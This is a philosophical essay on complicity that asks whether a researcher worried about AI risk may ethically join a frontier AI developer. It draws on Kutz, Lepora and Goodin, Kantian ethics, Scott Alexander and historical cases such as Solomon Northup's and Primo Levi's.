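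Christopher Kutz's main example is the firebombing of Dresden in the Second World War. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk he gave, lists his figures as 1,000 aircraft, 8,000 crew and perhaps 35,000 civilian deaths in one night. Historians now tend to put the deaths nearer 25,000. Just as many people would have died if one aircraft had stayed on the ground, so every crewman could claim that he made no difference and had no control over the result.

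Kutz replies with his complicity principle, quoted in the blog post, that anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrongdoing has to answer for what the group does, however little she changed the result. Someone participates intentionally, in his sense, when she means to do her part in what the group is doing. Knowing that her actions help isn't enough. A taxpayer, for example, may know that her money pays for a war without meaning to take part in it. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, thinks this is too narrow and would extend the principle to people who participate knowingly.

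The blog post's author thinks each crewman is accountable in this sense but shouldn't be accused of homicide. The author also thinks a crewman would be morally defective if he didn't care what had happened because his own bombs changed nothing. The crew owe regret, honest memory and perhaps some effort at repair. People who actually cause a harm carry a further kind of responsibility.

Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, uses an example to show why someone might stop looking for what each person caused. A villain collects money from hundreds of criminals to hire an assassin and receives far more than he needs, so one donor's money may go unused. Bazargan-Forward thinks that donor is still liable for the murder, but that theories based on causing harm cannot easily explain why.

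If Kutz is right, George would be accountable for the laboratory's weapons even if the other man would certainly have made them. Accountability is harder to judge for people on the edge of a group. The blog post's example is a journalist who travels with an army unit that kills a civilian. An independent tester who works inside an AI company but doesn't answer to it is in a similar position.

### Lepora and Goodin on degrees of complicity

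Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a theory with more gradations. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2017), a summary of their 2013 book of the same name, defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit the wrong together are "co-principals", and each is fully responsible for it. In their theory, a getaway driver who belongs to the gang is a co-principal and so more than complicit.

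They think Kutz confuses contributing with participating. In the book they imagine a woman who drugs her husband so that she can meet her lover. A doctor who knows of the plan prescribes the drugs for a large fee. He isn't participating in it, and he would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another, but they still consider him complicit. On their view, a person has a case to answer if she contributes to a wrong and knows, or could and should have known, that it is wrong and that she is contributing.

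How much blame she deserves is a further question. The formula, which Lepora and Goodin state in words, makes her blameworthiness for an act of complicity a function of four things:

- the badness of the principal wrong
- her responsibility for the contributory act
- the extent of her contribution
- the extent to which she shares the wrongdoer's purpose

They call this blame *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against her but that other considerations may outweigh it. An essay on the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the function as algebra:

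Blame = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

BF is the badness of the wrong, CF is the size of the person's contribution to it, and SP is shared purpose. RF, the responsibility factor, depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing and knew the act was wrong. If any of these is entirely missing, RF is zero and so is the blame, which is why a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but not to blame. Someone with no shared purpose can still deserve a lot of blame through the term that doesn't include SP.

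The factors have no natural units, so the formula is more useful for organising a judgement than for measuring anything. Oddly, the second term as written omits badness, so sharing a thief's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless SP already includes how bad the purpose is.

Replacement affects the contribution factor, mainly through what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. They list the ways the wrong might come about, weight each by its probability, and ask in what proportion a person's act would be necessary. Centrality also depends on the size of her contribution. The contribution factor also includes how close her act is to the wrong and how easily anyone could reverse it. If four marksmen in a firing squad hit the prisoner's heart at once, no single bullet is necessary. But each bullet would have been necessary if the other guns had jammed, so each marksman's act is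 "potentially essential", which is enough for complicity.

This works because guns sometimes jam. If they were certain not to, no marksman's bullet would be necessary in any possibility worth considering. Each man's centrality would fall to zero, and with it most or all of his blame for the death, even though the prisoner would still die. That seems wrong. In practice nobody can be so sure that someone else would take their place, but this problem gives some reason to think that Kutz is right about the certain case.

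Complicity can also be the right choice. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the defeated army and its militias controlled refugee camps in neighbouring countries, diverted food and used the refugees as a human shield. Aid organisations knew this and kept working there. Lepora and Goodin judge them complicit, and don't think their good intentions removed the blame for what they contributed to. But they think giving medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic was justified. Hugo Slim, reviewing their book, suggests that some readers will find this approach too consequentialist, but he values Lepora and Goodin's insistence that people recognise early that they have something to justify.

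### Three employees

Suppose three people work at the same frontier developer, and all of them joined freely and knew the risks. A pretraining engineer helps make a model more capable. An alignment researcher develops training methods that make it follow its makers' intentions. An evaluator tests it for dangerous abilities, and the company can't release it without her approval. The company then releases the model despite having good reason to think it dangerous, and this wrongs the public.

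On Kutz's theory, the engineer is accountable because she intends to do her part in the project of building and releasing the model. The evaluator who approves the release is accountable for the same reason. The alignment researcher might object that her own project is preventing harm. This would be convincing if she only studied the company's models and published warnings. It is less convincing if her methods go into the product, because then she too is doing a part that the company assigned her in making something it can sell.

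Lepora and Goodin's formula separates the three more sharply. The numbers below are invented. Responsibility is 1 and badness is 10 throughout.

| | Pretraining engineer | Alignment researcher | Evaluator who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, if nobody would replace her | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shared purpose | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blame | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Contribution, if replacement is 90% likely | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
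| Blame | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The engineer contributes a lot, but many decisions lie between her work and the release. She also wants the company to ship the most powerful model first, so she shares its purpose, though nobody there wants a catastrophe. The alignment researcher contributes something, because a model that ignores instructions would be hard to sell. The release can't happen without the evaluator's approval, which is the last step. Lepora and Goodin add that a special duty makes a failure worse, as when a lifeguard lets a swimmer drown, so 8 may be too low for the evaluator.

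Likely replacement then removes nine tenths of the blame from the researcher and the evaluator, but only about half from the engineer, because it doesn't reduce the part of her blame that comes from wanting what the company wants. (Cutting the whole contribution to a tenth is a simplification, because replacement doesn't change how close an act is to the harm.) If she were certain to be replaced, her blame would still be 2. But by Lepora and Goodin's own definition, an act that could never affect the wrong isn't complicity, so they would have to call her blameworthy for something else.

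The results also depend on when the wrongdoing begins. If training such a model is already wrong, the engineer helps commit the wrong and is a co-principal. Similarly, according to the essay on the book, a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm merely contributes to later abuses, while consultants who install a tracking system for an oppressive government commit the abuse with that government.

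The theories differ most on an evaluator who refuses to approve the release and is overruled by her managers. On Lepora and Goodin's account, she contributed little or nothing to this release. Her case is less clear under Kutz's principle. She meant to do her part in the company's testing process, which the company may advertise to the public, but she used that part to oppose the wrong. It would be strange to hold her accountable in the same way as the engineer.

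Lepora and Goodin also disagree with Kutz about outsiders. On their account, a supplier who knowingly sells the company equipment for a reckless project is complicit even if he takes no part in the project. Lawford-Smith prefers their theory to Kutz's for shoppers who buy sweatshop goods. If one shopper said that "we" should stop exploiting the poor, another could fairly ask who "we" are. Employees can't ask that, because they have joined an organisation with managers, plans and assigned tasks, so Kutz's theory fits them better than it fits shoppers.

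Under both theories, a person may have to answer for a harm she didn't want, and an employee isn't excused merely because someone else would have done the same. Kutz gives the stronger reason for rejecting that excuse, while Lepora and Goodin better explain why the three employees don't deserve equal blame.

### How much good would justify a harmful job?

Someone who accepts that she would be complicit may still think the good outweighs the harm. 80,000 Hours examined this reasoning in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job in order to do more good?* (first published in June 2017). The article advises against taking a career with seriously harmful direct effects in the vast majority of cases, even when the overall benefits seem larger. It rejects "do no harm" as a rule for careers because every career does some harm. Doctors make fatal mistakes, for example, and nobody thinks this makes it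 wrong to become a doctor.

Five reasons support this presumption. The job may violate people's rights. It may do hidden damage, for instance by making similar jobs look more acceptable to people who won't use them for good. 80,000 Hours expects hidden damage even if someone else would have taken the job. The person's estimate of the benefits is probably too optimistic, especially if she stands to gain money or status. She might also be wrong about ethics, since only 23.6% of 931 philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. And a harmless job that is almost as good is often available.

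The presumption has exceptions when the benefits are large enough. 80,000 Hours's rough impression of the philosophical literature is that many people would permit a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times larger. More consequentialist thinkers might accept 10 times, and stricter ones might demand over 1,000. If the harm is a side effect and not the means to the good, 2 to 5 times might be enough. These figures assume that the person knows the harms and benefits, and she should require a higher ratio if she is guessing at them.

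In AI, the benefit and the harm are both changes in the risk of catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out and doesn't make this test easier to pass. An engineer whose work adds a thousandth of a percentage point to the risk would have to remove a tenth of a point to reach the 100 to 1 ratio, and few people could show that they had done so. An alignment researcher whose work speeds up AI as a side effect might need to remove only two to five times the risk she adds, which is far more plausible.

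Even her case raises a problem of consent, though. 80,000 Hours says it is probably best not to take a job if its benefits are less than 100 times its harms and the people who bear the harm haven't consented. The public hasn't agreed to the risks of frontier AI. How much this counts against a safety researcher depends on whether we see her as imposing the risk or as reducing one that her employer imposes.

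80,000 Hours is cautious about entering a harmful industry to improve it, but doesn't rule it out. It gives the example of someone working at a factory farm for a year to expose the conditions or develop better welfare standards. It considers this more acceptable if the person's own job doesn't directly harm the animals, and it advises consulting people outside the industry first.

The presumption also covers individual acts within an acceptable job. 80,000 Hours rules out covering up unethical behaviour by someone doing important work. An evaluator who hides a failed test to keep her job and run the next one would break this rule, even if her replacement would have hidden it too.

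## What do Kantian accounts of complicity say about joining?

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that whether an act is right or wrong depends on the principle the person acts on, not on the results. On his view, an evaluator who hides a failed test can't justify it by pointing out that her replacement would have hidden it too. A worried researcher may still be permitted to join a frontier developer, depending on exactly what she would do there and why. Kantians disagree about how far other people's wrongdoing changes what she may do.

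### Kant's two tests

Kant called the principle behind an act its maxim. A maxim states the act and its purpose, for example "I will make a false promise to get some cash." He gave several formulas for testing maxims and thought they were equivalent.

Under Kant's Formula of Universal Law, a person may act only on a maxim that she could will everyone to follow. Philosophers dispute what goes wrong when a maxim fails. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, treats the failure as practical, meaning that the act would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone used it. If everybody who needed cash made false promises, lenders would stop believing them and nobody would get any cash. The swindler relies on other people's honesty, so he is making an exception of himself. A maxim of never helping anyone fails more subtly. Everyone could follow it, but Kant thought nobody could consistently want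 this, since we all need help at some point.

The Formula of Humanity requires us to treat people "always as an end and never as a means only". Korsgaard takes this to mean that we must treat people only in ways they could agree to. Someone who lends money on a false promise of repayment can't agree to what is happening, because she doesn't know the promise is false. If she knew and handed over the money anyway, she would be making a gift. To be able to agree, a person has to know what is going on and have some power over it. Korsgaard calls deception and coercion the most fundamental ways of wronging people because deception takes away that knowledge and coercion takes away that power. Both wrong the victim even if she would have said yes if asked.

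### Testing the decision to join

A researcher might act on the maxim "I will take a post in a dangerous enterprise to make it less dangerous than it would be with my replacement." Could everyone in her position do the same and still achieve that purpose?

In the earlier example of a company with 100 posts and 110 qualified people, suppose that 60 of those people fear the work and all 60 join, each acting on this maxim. The company fills the other 40 posts from the 50 people who aren't worried, which leaves 10 of them waiting. If one of the 60 left, one of those 10 would replace her. Each of the 60 therefore makes the company less dangerous than it would be with her replacement, so the maxim passes.

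If all 110 were worried, each person's replacement would be just as careful as she is, and joining would no longer serve its purpose. Strictly speaking, the maxim would then fail, but only because careful people already held every post, which hardly suggests exploitation. Philosophers are familiar with this kind of false alarm. A plan to play tennis on Sunday mornings, when the courts are empty, also fails because the courts would fill up if everyone adopted it.

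Passing the universalisation test offers only limited reassurance, though. If all sixty had refused, the company would have had at most fifty people for its hundred posts. By joining, they make each post safer but also let the company run at full size. The words "than with my replacement" obscure this by holding everyone else's conduct fixed, which universalising a maxim is meant to prevent.

Without the comparison, the maxim becomes "I will take a post in a dangerous enterprise to reduce the danger." If sixty people follow it, and the enterprise can keep its present speed only because they do, the method may defeat its own purpose. Whether it does is a factual question about how much danger their care removes and how much their labour adds. The maxim has a good chance of passing if the sixty are evaluators and alignment researchers, whose absence might not slow the company much, and a much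 worse chance if they train the models.

Some descriptions of joining cause no trouble. For example, "I will study how to control dangerous models at a company that makes them, and publish what I find" doesn't rely on anyone else behaving differently. But "I will pretend to share the company's aims so that I can slow it down from inside" closely resembles a false promise, because employers would stop believing applicants if every worried applicant did this.

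Since a small change of wording can reverse the result, a researcher might keep rewording her maxim until it passes. Kant would say she isn't free to do so, because her maxim is the principle she is actually acting on. One way to find it is to ask what she would do if the facts were different. If she would still take the post after learning that the runner-up was just as careful, because of the pay or the interesting work, then her maxim has nothing to do with who would replace her, and she should test the maxim about pay or interest instead. Kant doubted that anyone can be certain of her own motives, so this check is helpful but not conclusive.

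The Formula of Humanity shifts attention to the people at risk. Korsgaard applies her two conditions to acts that depend on the other person's ignorance or powerlessness, as a swindle does. The public knows little about what frontier developers are building and has little power over it, but that alone does not violate the conditions. A company that hides alarming test results from its customers clearly violates them. A safety researcher who helps write a reassuring account of those results is taking part in the deception, however good her other work is.

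A company that is honest about the risk and imposes it anyway is a less clear case. It doesn't need people to be ignorant, but one could argue that it needs them to be powerless, since people who could stop it might well do so.

### "Others will do it anyway"

Suppose an engineer's maxim is "I will help build a system that may kill people, because others will build it anyway." If a hundred engineers all follow it, each helps build the system because the other ninety-nine will. But those others will build it only because they follow the same maxim, and if all hundred refused, it would no longer be true that others will build it anyway. So that claim can't give the group a reason to build the system.

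Kant's view of responsibility also rules out the excuse that someone else would have taken the job. As Korsgaard explains it, each person is responsible for the part of what happens in the world that they initiate. If a researcher turns down a job and someone else takes it, he is responsible for what he does there, and she isn't complicit in it. Kant thus rejects what Bernard Williams called negative responsibility. But if she takes the job, she is responsible for her own work, even if another candidate would have done it.

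The philosopher Alan Gewirth defended refusal with a similar principle, which *Two views on political lesser evil* (Garcia Gibson, 2018) sets out and criticises. In his example, terrorists threaten to explode a nuclear bomb over a city unless a lawyer called Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thought that Abrams must refuse, and that he wouldn't be responsible for the deaths, because the terrorists' decision would come between his refusal and the explosion.

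Garcia Gibson's counterexample is a driver about to run down a man who can't see or hear her coming. A bystander who could easily push him clear has a duty to do it, even though the driver would be the one who killed him. Using Gewirth's principle to argue against joining an AI company raises another problem. A capability engineer could say that her managers' reckless decision to release the model came between her work and the harm, and the principle would then excuse her for joining as readily as it excuses someone else for refusing.

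Kantians can still take other people's conduct into account, because a maxim can include the circumstances in which someone acts. The best-known dispute about Kant's ethics is over how much difference other people's conduct makes.

### The murderer at the door

In a 1797 essay on a "supposed right to lie", Kant imagines a murderer who is pursuing a householder's friend and asks the householder whether the friend is inside. Kant says the householder must not lie. If he tells the truth, the neighbours might catch the murderer while he searches the house. If he says his friend is out, and the friend has slipped away unnoticed, the murderer might meet the friend in the street and kill him. Kant thinks the householder would then be responsible for the death, even in law.

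Korsgaard thinks Kant's two formulas lead to different answers here. Under the Formula of Universal Law, the lie is permissible. A murderer who asks such a question assumes the householder doesn't know he is a murderer, so he would believe the lie even if everyone lied to murderers. Because he is himself deceiving the householder, the test doesn't protect him from being lied to. Under the Formula of Humanity, however, every lie is wrong, because nobody can agree to be deceived.

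To reconcile them, she borrows John Rawls's distinction between ideal theory, which describes how people should act in a world where everyone else does what is right, and non-ideal theory, which deals with the world as it is. Korsgaard treats the Formula of Humanity as an ideal that should govern daily life, but it becomes a goal to work towards when living up to it would make a person "a tool of evil". The Formula of Universal Law is a minimum standard that applies in all circumstances.

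So the householder may lie. Korsgaard thinks he also ought to, partly because he should help his friend and partly out of self-respect, since the murderer is trying to use the householder's honesty to kill. But he can still regret having to lie. If he tells the truth, he behaves badly but does not become an accessory to the killing.

On Korsgaard's theory, a researcher who believes that several companies are racing recklessly might be justified in doing things that would be wrong in an ideal world of conscientious people. But she would have to be working towards a situation in which the public knows about the risk and has a say in it. That goal is consistent with pressing the company to publish its test results, but not with helping to hide them. She should also choose the least objectionable way of pursuing it, which might be to take a job somewhere else.

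The householder is an awkward model for the researcher, though. He lies to stop the murderer, and he doesn't help him to keep a worse assistant from taking the job. Korsgaard also says that the right to lie comes from the murderer's deceptive methods, and that we may not deceive people merely because we think their purposes are bad. Her theory gives more support to an employee who resists a wrong than to one who helps with it in the hope of making it less bad.

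Her reading makes Kant's harsh view of the liar's responsibility more plausible. The liar answers for the consequences because he has tried to take the decision away from other people. A researcher who joins a company while hiding her views so that she can steer it does the same. If her plan went wrong, she would have more to answer for than a researcher who says openly what she thinks and leaves the decision to her managers.

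### Hill on doing the lesser evil

Most people would forgive the householder's lie. In *Moral purity and the lesser evil*, first published in 1983, Hill (2012) considers a much worse act, the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. President Truman apparently saw the bombing as a wrong to many innocent people that would prevent far more deaths, and he blamed the Japanese leaders for forcing the choice on him. Hill points out that in a morally perfect world, nobody would have to decide whether to do one evil to stop someone else from doing a greater one.

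Hill uses "purists" for people who would never do a lesser evil to prevent a greater one, and "pragmatists" for people who always would. His own view is between the two. According to Garcia Gibson, Hill thinks a person should do the lesser evil only to prevent a substantially greater one, and must allow for the chance that this will fail.

Hill defends the limit by considering what life would be like without it. We want to deal with other people on terms of mutual respect, and we want our acts to express our values. We also want to know roughly what our duties are, which we couldn't if we always had to be ready to prevent other people's crimes. Friendship would suffer too, because nobody would feel secure with a friend who promised never to lie to her or beat her unless it prevented something worse elsewhere. In a later essay, *Making Exceptions without Abandoning the Principle*, Hill argues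 from Kant's idea of human dignity that even moral rules against killing can have legitimate exceptions.

Garcia Gibson, a pragmatist about politics, replies that respect and integrity give reasons to take part as well as to refuse, because someone who stands by also fails the victims of the greater evil. He accepts Hill's points about predictable duties and friendship, but thinks politicians give up these protections when they take office. A safety researcher is partly in their position. She has volunteered for a job preventing harm, so she can't object that its demands are unpredictable. But politicians owe their special duties to the public, while her contract is with the company.

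Garcia Gibson also admits that people tend to overrate what their lesser evil will achieve, especially when they stand to gain from it. He adds that self-interest can also make people see evil where there is none, like a thieving politician who persuades himself that punishing thieves is wrong. He says in a footnote that someone who is ignorant of the probabilities should avoid doing the certain evil. If so, even a defender of the lesser evil would not permit a capability researcher to do work she believes is harmful when she has no idea whether her influence on the company will make up for it. An interpretability researcher may not need a lesser-evil justification, if nothing she does in the job is itself an evil.

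### Driver on letting others use you

Julia Driver's chapter "Kantian Complicity" appears in *Reason, Value, and Respect*, edited by Timmons and Johnson (2015). According to a review of the collection, Driver argues that Kant's ethics can make better sense of complicity than consequentialism can, because people are often complicit without making any causal difference.

In an earlier blog post, *Featured Philosop-her*, Driver (2014) distinguishes participation complicity, such as helping to plan a robbery, from tolerance complicity, in which a person lets a wrong pass without speaking out. Staying silent can seem wrong even when speaking up would change nobody's mind or behaviour. In the chapter, she explains tolerance complicity as a lack of integrity. Someone who doesn't stand up for her values in effect lets other people use her for purposes she doesn't share. Korsgaard's householder would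 do something similar if he let the murderer use his honesty.

A frontier developer can use a respected safety researcher's reputation as well as her code. She may think the company is releasing models far too quickly, and say nothing because the managers have stopped listening. Outsiders then see a careful person who appears content. On Driver's account, she has a moral reason to speak up even if doing so wouldn't change the release schedule at all.

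It is harder to explain why participation is wrong when it makes no difference. Driver's example is Rebecca, who hates sweatshops and cares about the people who work in them, but buys a blouse from a company so large that it won't react to one sale. She does no harm and shows no lack of concern. She also doesn't intend her purchase to be part of the exploitation, so she isn't complicit on an account based on intention, like Kutz's. One might say that she dishonours the workers the company has already exploited. Rebecca could answer that some vegetarians will eat a spare chicken dinner on a plane if the airline would otherwise throw it away, because no future chicken will suffer for it.

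Driver tentatively proposes that people have to consider how others could reasonably interpret their actions, as well as what they themselves mean by them. Rebecca may mean nothing by buying the blouse, but an onlooker could reasonably take her to accept how the company makes it.

If an alignment researcher joins a frontier developer, others can reasonably infer that she finds it an acceptable place to work. She changes that inference if she publicly states what she opposes, but not if she keeps her reservations private. This argument has some merit, although the people at risk would presumably care more about the effects of her work than about what it expresses. Reasonable onlookers also disagree about what taking such a job expresses.

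Driver thinks complicity counts against an act, but she told a reader of her post that an act of complicity isn't wrongful if it is the best option the person has. She also said that cases like Rebecca's are a problem for moral theories in general, so she sounds less confident in a Kantian solution than the review suggests. In *A Kantian Response to Futility Worries?*, Michaelson considers the same question as it applies to eating meat, and asks whether Kantians can infer what each of us should do alone from what we should do together.

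### Clean hands

Many people think a researcher who, for Kantian reasons, refuses to join is looking after her own conscience while everyone else bears the risk. The legal philosopher Gardner raised a version of this complaint in response to Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that lies might come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Gardner asked how a wrong can come "through" someone who makes no difference to it, and concluded that a person is implicated in someone else's wrong only by causally contributing to it.

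Kant evidently thought that people could share the guilt for a crime they had not caused. He wrote that if the people of an island decided to disband and scatter, they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison, or they would share in the guilt for the murder. Few people now find that example attractive, but *Complicity and Normative Control* offers a more modern defence of the same idea. It argues that citizens whose state failed to outlaw serious crimes could be complicit in those crimes without having causally contributed to them.

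A Kantian can answer the charge of self-absorption more directly. A swindle is wrong because of what the swindler does to the lender, not because of the state of his own soul. Likewise, a researcher who won't help a company mislead people about its product is thinking of those people. But Kant also thought we have a duty to help others, and turning down a job doesn't fulfill it. The charge does apply to someone who believes that AI threatens everyone and does nothing except decline an offer.

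A researcher might have to do more than act well by herself. *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* contrasts two readings of Kant. On the usual individualistic reading, a person of good will could presumably just refuse to be complicit. On the other, we act morally by joining others to give our shared lives a moral structure. On this second reading, a researcher who refuses would also have reason to help build a public agreement among researchers about what they won't do.

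These answers work better for some versions of Kant's ethics than for others. Korsgaard allows the householder to lie because she says it seems grotesque to tell the truth and then disclaim responsibility for the result. *The Moral Importance of Dirty Hands* (1992) goes further, arguing that the wish to be invulnerable to moral compromise deserves respect, but that a theory that ignores the possibility of moral tragedy is too optimistic about human life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes people who think that averting a catastrophe can require doing evil, and who still call it evil. Korsgaard's householder, who lies and regrets it, is fairly close to them, but Korsgaard thinks some acts must never be done whatever the stakes, which is hard to accept if the stakes include human extinction.

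### Alexander's rule about broken norms

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, looks for a general theory of deontological bars in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026). He begins with a version of universal law, that you should act as if your maxim would become a general law. This explains why nobody should assassinate elected leaders. But it also seems to imply that Ukraine should abolish its army, because war would end if every country did so. The result would be disastrous if Ukraine did it alone.

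Alexander next tries the rule "Don't be the first person to defect from a generally functioning norm." This rule lets Ukraine keep its army, because other countries have armies too. But he sees that people eager to break a norm will always find signs that it has stopped functioning. He is also bothered that the rule would let him exaggerate a good charity's merits on his blog to attract donations. He still thinks he shouldn't do this, even though so many people spread mild misinformation online that no functioning norm forbids it.

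The best rule Alexander can find is that you shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so far that you would be following it while your enemy breaks it. Under this rule, Ukraine can keep its army, but Alexander has to be honest, because other bloggers' misinformation isn't directed against him and doesn't doom him to lose. He admits he can't say how much he would have to lose before dishonesty was justified. Having 10% fewer subscribers wouldn't be enough, and he doubts any figure would be.

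He then applies the rule to AI. Tens of thousands of people work for AI companies and investors have put in hundreds of billions of dollars, so any norm against supporting such companies has thoroughly broken down. He also doesn't see another group that is holding back from supporting the least responsible companies and that people would betray by supporting the most responsible ones. For now, he concludes that supporting the most responsible companies doesn't break a deontological bar.

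But he notices that the same reasoning would allow someone to take a job as a slightly less brutal concentration camp guard. He thinks that to turn that job down, a person must act as if everyone would follow her rule, even though she knows they won't. That leaves him with no answer to the disarmament problem.

Kant can avoid this problem because his test rules out maxims that couldn't be universal, but doesn't require everything that would be good if everyone did it. "We will keep an army to deter attack as long as our neighbours have armies" could be every country's policy. Korsgaard notes that Kant didn't expect nations to be pacifists, and that he drew up rules for war with peace as the long-term aim. So a Kantian can accept Ukraine keeping its army and still refuse to be a guard, because of how guards treat prisoners. Alexander's rule is about norms among the people who act and leaves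 out the victims.

That solution doesn't settle the AI case, where most employees neither coerce nor deceive anyone directly. But it does mean that breaking a norm can wrong somebody even when everyone else is already breaking it. Alexander may also assume too quickly that nobody is holding back. Some researchers have given up capability work on principle, and anyone who takes a capability job undoes a little of what they achieved, though there may be too few of them for their restraint to count as a norm.

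### Whose beliefs count?

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, an online reply to Alexander, argues that any bar on supporting AI companies assumes a belief that the company may do great harm. It gives the example of an AI company that helps cute puppies, which nobody thinks it is wrong to work for. On this view, the bar should apply only to people who believe their company may do great harm. An employee who sincerely thinks her company is safe doesn't break it, even if she is mistaken. Someone who disagrees with her should tell her she has the facts wrong, not accuse her of violating a rule.

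Readers objected that rules would then lose their purpose. People adopt a rule to override their own conclusions about what is best, and it can coordinate them only if it binds people whose beliefs and values differ. One reader thought that "thou shalt not kill" is strong because it is short, and that a community can't organise itself around it once it has exceptions for people with good reasons. The author replied that the commandment was never that simple. People drive cars knowing that they might kill someone, and nobody thinks they are breaking it. People really mean to forbid murder, which requires intent.

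Both sides have a point, because my belief about what I am doing is separate from my belief about whether it is worth doing. A murderer has to know he is killing someone, but believing that the world will be better off doesn't exempt him from the rule against murder. A rule against reckless AI work could likewise apply to everyone who knew the work was reckless, including those who thought they had excellent reasons for it.

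Oddly, this means that a safety researcher who joins because the danger frightens her might be breaking the rule, while a capability engineer who has never taken the danger seriously isn't. Kant has the same problem, since a person's maxim depends on what she thinks she is doing. Lepora and Goodin's theory has less of this problem because they also hold people responsible for what they should have known.

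### The argument over racing

Other people in the AI debate think the rule is much simpler. LessWrong is an online forum where people have argued about AI risk for many years. In one exchange there, a critic of the AI companies argued that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, breaks an obvious rule against building a doomsday machine. His opponent wasn't sure that Anthropic's actions were good, but thought that a plan roughly like Anthropic's could be good.

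The opponent's main argument was that a murder victim would otherwise have lived, whereas if one company stops, another may build AGI and everyone may die anyway. If there is a realistic chance of disaster either way, he thought it could be permissible to add some risk in one way while reducing the total, provided that one had allowed for overconfidence and other biases. He would call it highly reckless for a company to continue if it could end the danger by stopping on its own. He compared the actual situation to nuclear weapons, where he wants countries to disarm together but doesn't want one to disarm alone.

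The critic replied that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still can't murder him yourself, even if your method is slightly less likely to succeed. He also thought his opponent was wrong to assume that AGI was inevitable, because governments could ban training runs above a certain size, and then nobody would build it in the next decade or two. In his view, people who treat its arrival as certain excuse themselves from responsibility, like a general who calls war inevitable and then starts one. His deeper reason for wanting a rule was that we are bad at predicting the consequences of breaking one, and that people are most tempted to trust their own calculations when the stakes are high.

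The opponent offered a different comparison. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would probably die without it. The critic replied that the surgeon needs the patient's consent. The comparison is better than the critic allowed in one respect, because the people a careful AI company puts at risk are also the people it hopes to save, which isn't true in Bob's case. But consent is a serious problem for the comparison. Doctors can operate on an unconscious patient without consent because they can't ask him, and that exception doesn't apply to the public, who can be asked.

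The critic asked where his opponent would draw the line, and gave two examples of projects that he himself would call only morally murky. One is a company that loudly tells everyone it may be building a doomsday machine and campaigns for governments to shut down its whole industry. The other is a company that never develops or releases frontier capabilities, whose staff promise not to do so elsewhere, and which uses its position to warn people. The opponent took this as a sign that they disagreed only about what counts as a good enough reason. A third participant thought the opponent had misunderstood, and said that asking to be stopped is more like asking for consent than showing that the results will be good.

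Korsgaard's two conditions help show how much such a request achieves. A company that announces the danger gives people the knowledge they need to agree or refuse. But they also need some power to refuse, and the opponent himself doubted that governments reliably act on what their citizens want. The safeguards that Altman and Amodei requested at the United Nations also fall well short of closing the industry.

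The critic was mainly talking about companies, but he also held their staff responsible. He said that a senior official in a party that commits genocide shares the responsibility, even if the official only did paperwork in another department. A safety researcher can reply that, unlike the official, she was trying to prevent the disaster. She can also do part of what the critic asks without her employer's help, by saying publicly what she thinks the company is risking and that she would support a law to stop it. But she can't give the public the power to pass that law, and her employer goes on training models while she waits.

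## Is a safety researcher like an overseer who serves under coercion?

If a person may take a harmful job because she would do less harm in it than her replacement, it seems she may also work in a concentration camp. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander mentions a Twitter poll about whether people would become camp guards if they expected to get away with being only 90% as brutal as their average colleague. If only the consequences count, the answer should be yes, and Alexander's own rule about broken norms couldn't rule out the job either.

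A real applicant would have to guess both the 90% and how much leniency the camp would tolerate. The guard in the poll is also a volunteer, whom nobody threatens and who could earn a living some other way. A coerced overseer, such as a prisoner functionary or an enslaved driver, is forced to supervise or control fellow victims. We often sympathise with coerced overseers even when they did terrible things. A safety researcher who says she is softening a dangerous enterprise from inside can sound like one of them, but she deserves the same sympathy only if she shares the features that explain it.

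### Overseers who were victims too

Solomon Northup was a free Black man from New York whom kidnappers sold into slavery in 1841. In his memoir *Twelve Years a Slave* (1853), he describes how Edwin Epps, a Louisiana cotton planter, made him a driver, who had to use a whip to keep the other enslaved people working. Northup didn't dare to be lenient while Epps stood beside him, but he learned to crack the whip within a hair's breadth of people's backs without touching them. When he saw Epps watching from a distance, he cracked it vigorously, and the others writhed and screamed as they had agreed.

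Few people offer a better example of moderating a cruel system from inside than Northup. He could see each time whether the whip had touched anyone, and the people he was protecting knew about the trick and helped with it. But the trick had limits. Epps once ordered him to flog a young woman called Patsey, who had gone to a neighbouring plantation for soap. Northup struck her more than thirty times, then threw down the whip and refused to go on, although Epps threatened him with a worse flogging. Epps then picked up the whip and beat her much harder than Northup had, so the replacement argument, applied strictly, implies that Northup's refusal was a mistake.

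Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, wrote about prisoners who worked for the camp authorities in *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986). He called their position the "grey zone". The group included sweepers and kettle-washers, who did harmless jobs for a little extra soup, and Kapos, who commanded work squads. Levi observed that a Kapo could beat other prisoners to death without being punished, but could lose the post for not being harsh enough. The volunteer in the poll might likewise lose the job of guard for being only 90% as brutal as the rest.

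Some prisoners took these posts to help the camp's secret resistance, and others enjoyed the power. Levi didn't judge them all alike. He was most reluctant to judge the Special Squads, the mostly Jewish prisoners whom the SS forced to run the crematoria and then murdered. He asked his readers to think about them with pity and rigour, but to suspend judgement. He also refused to treat victims and murderers as interchangeable. He thought the heaviest guilt lay with the regime that had put the prisoners in this position. A safety researcher can't claim leniency on those grounds, because she applied for her post.

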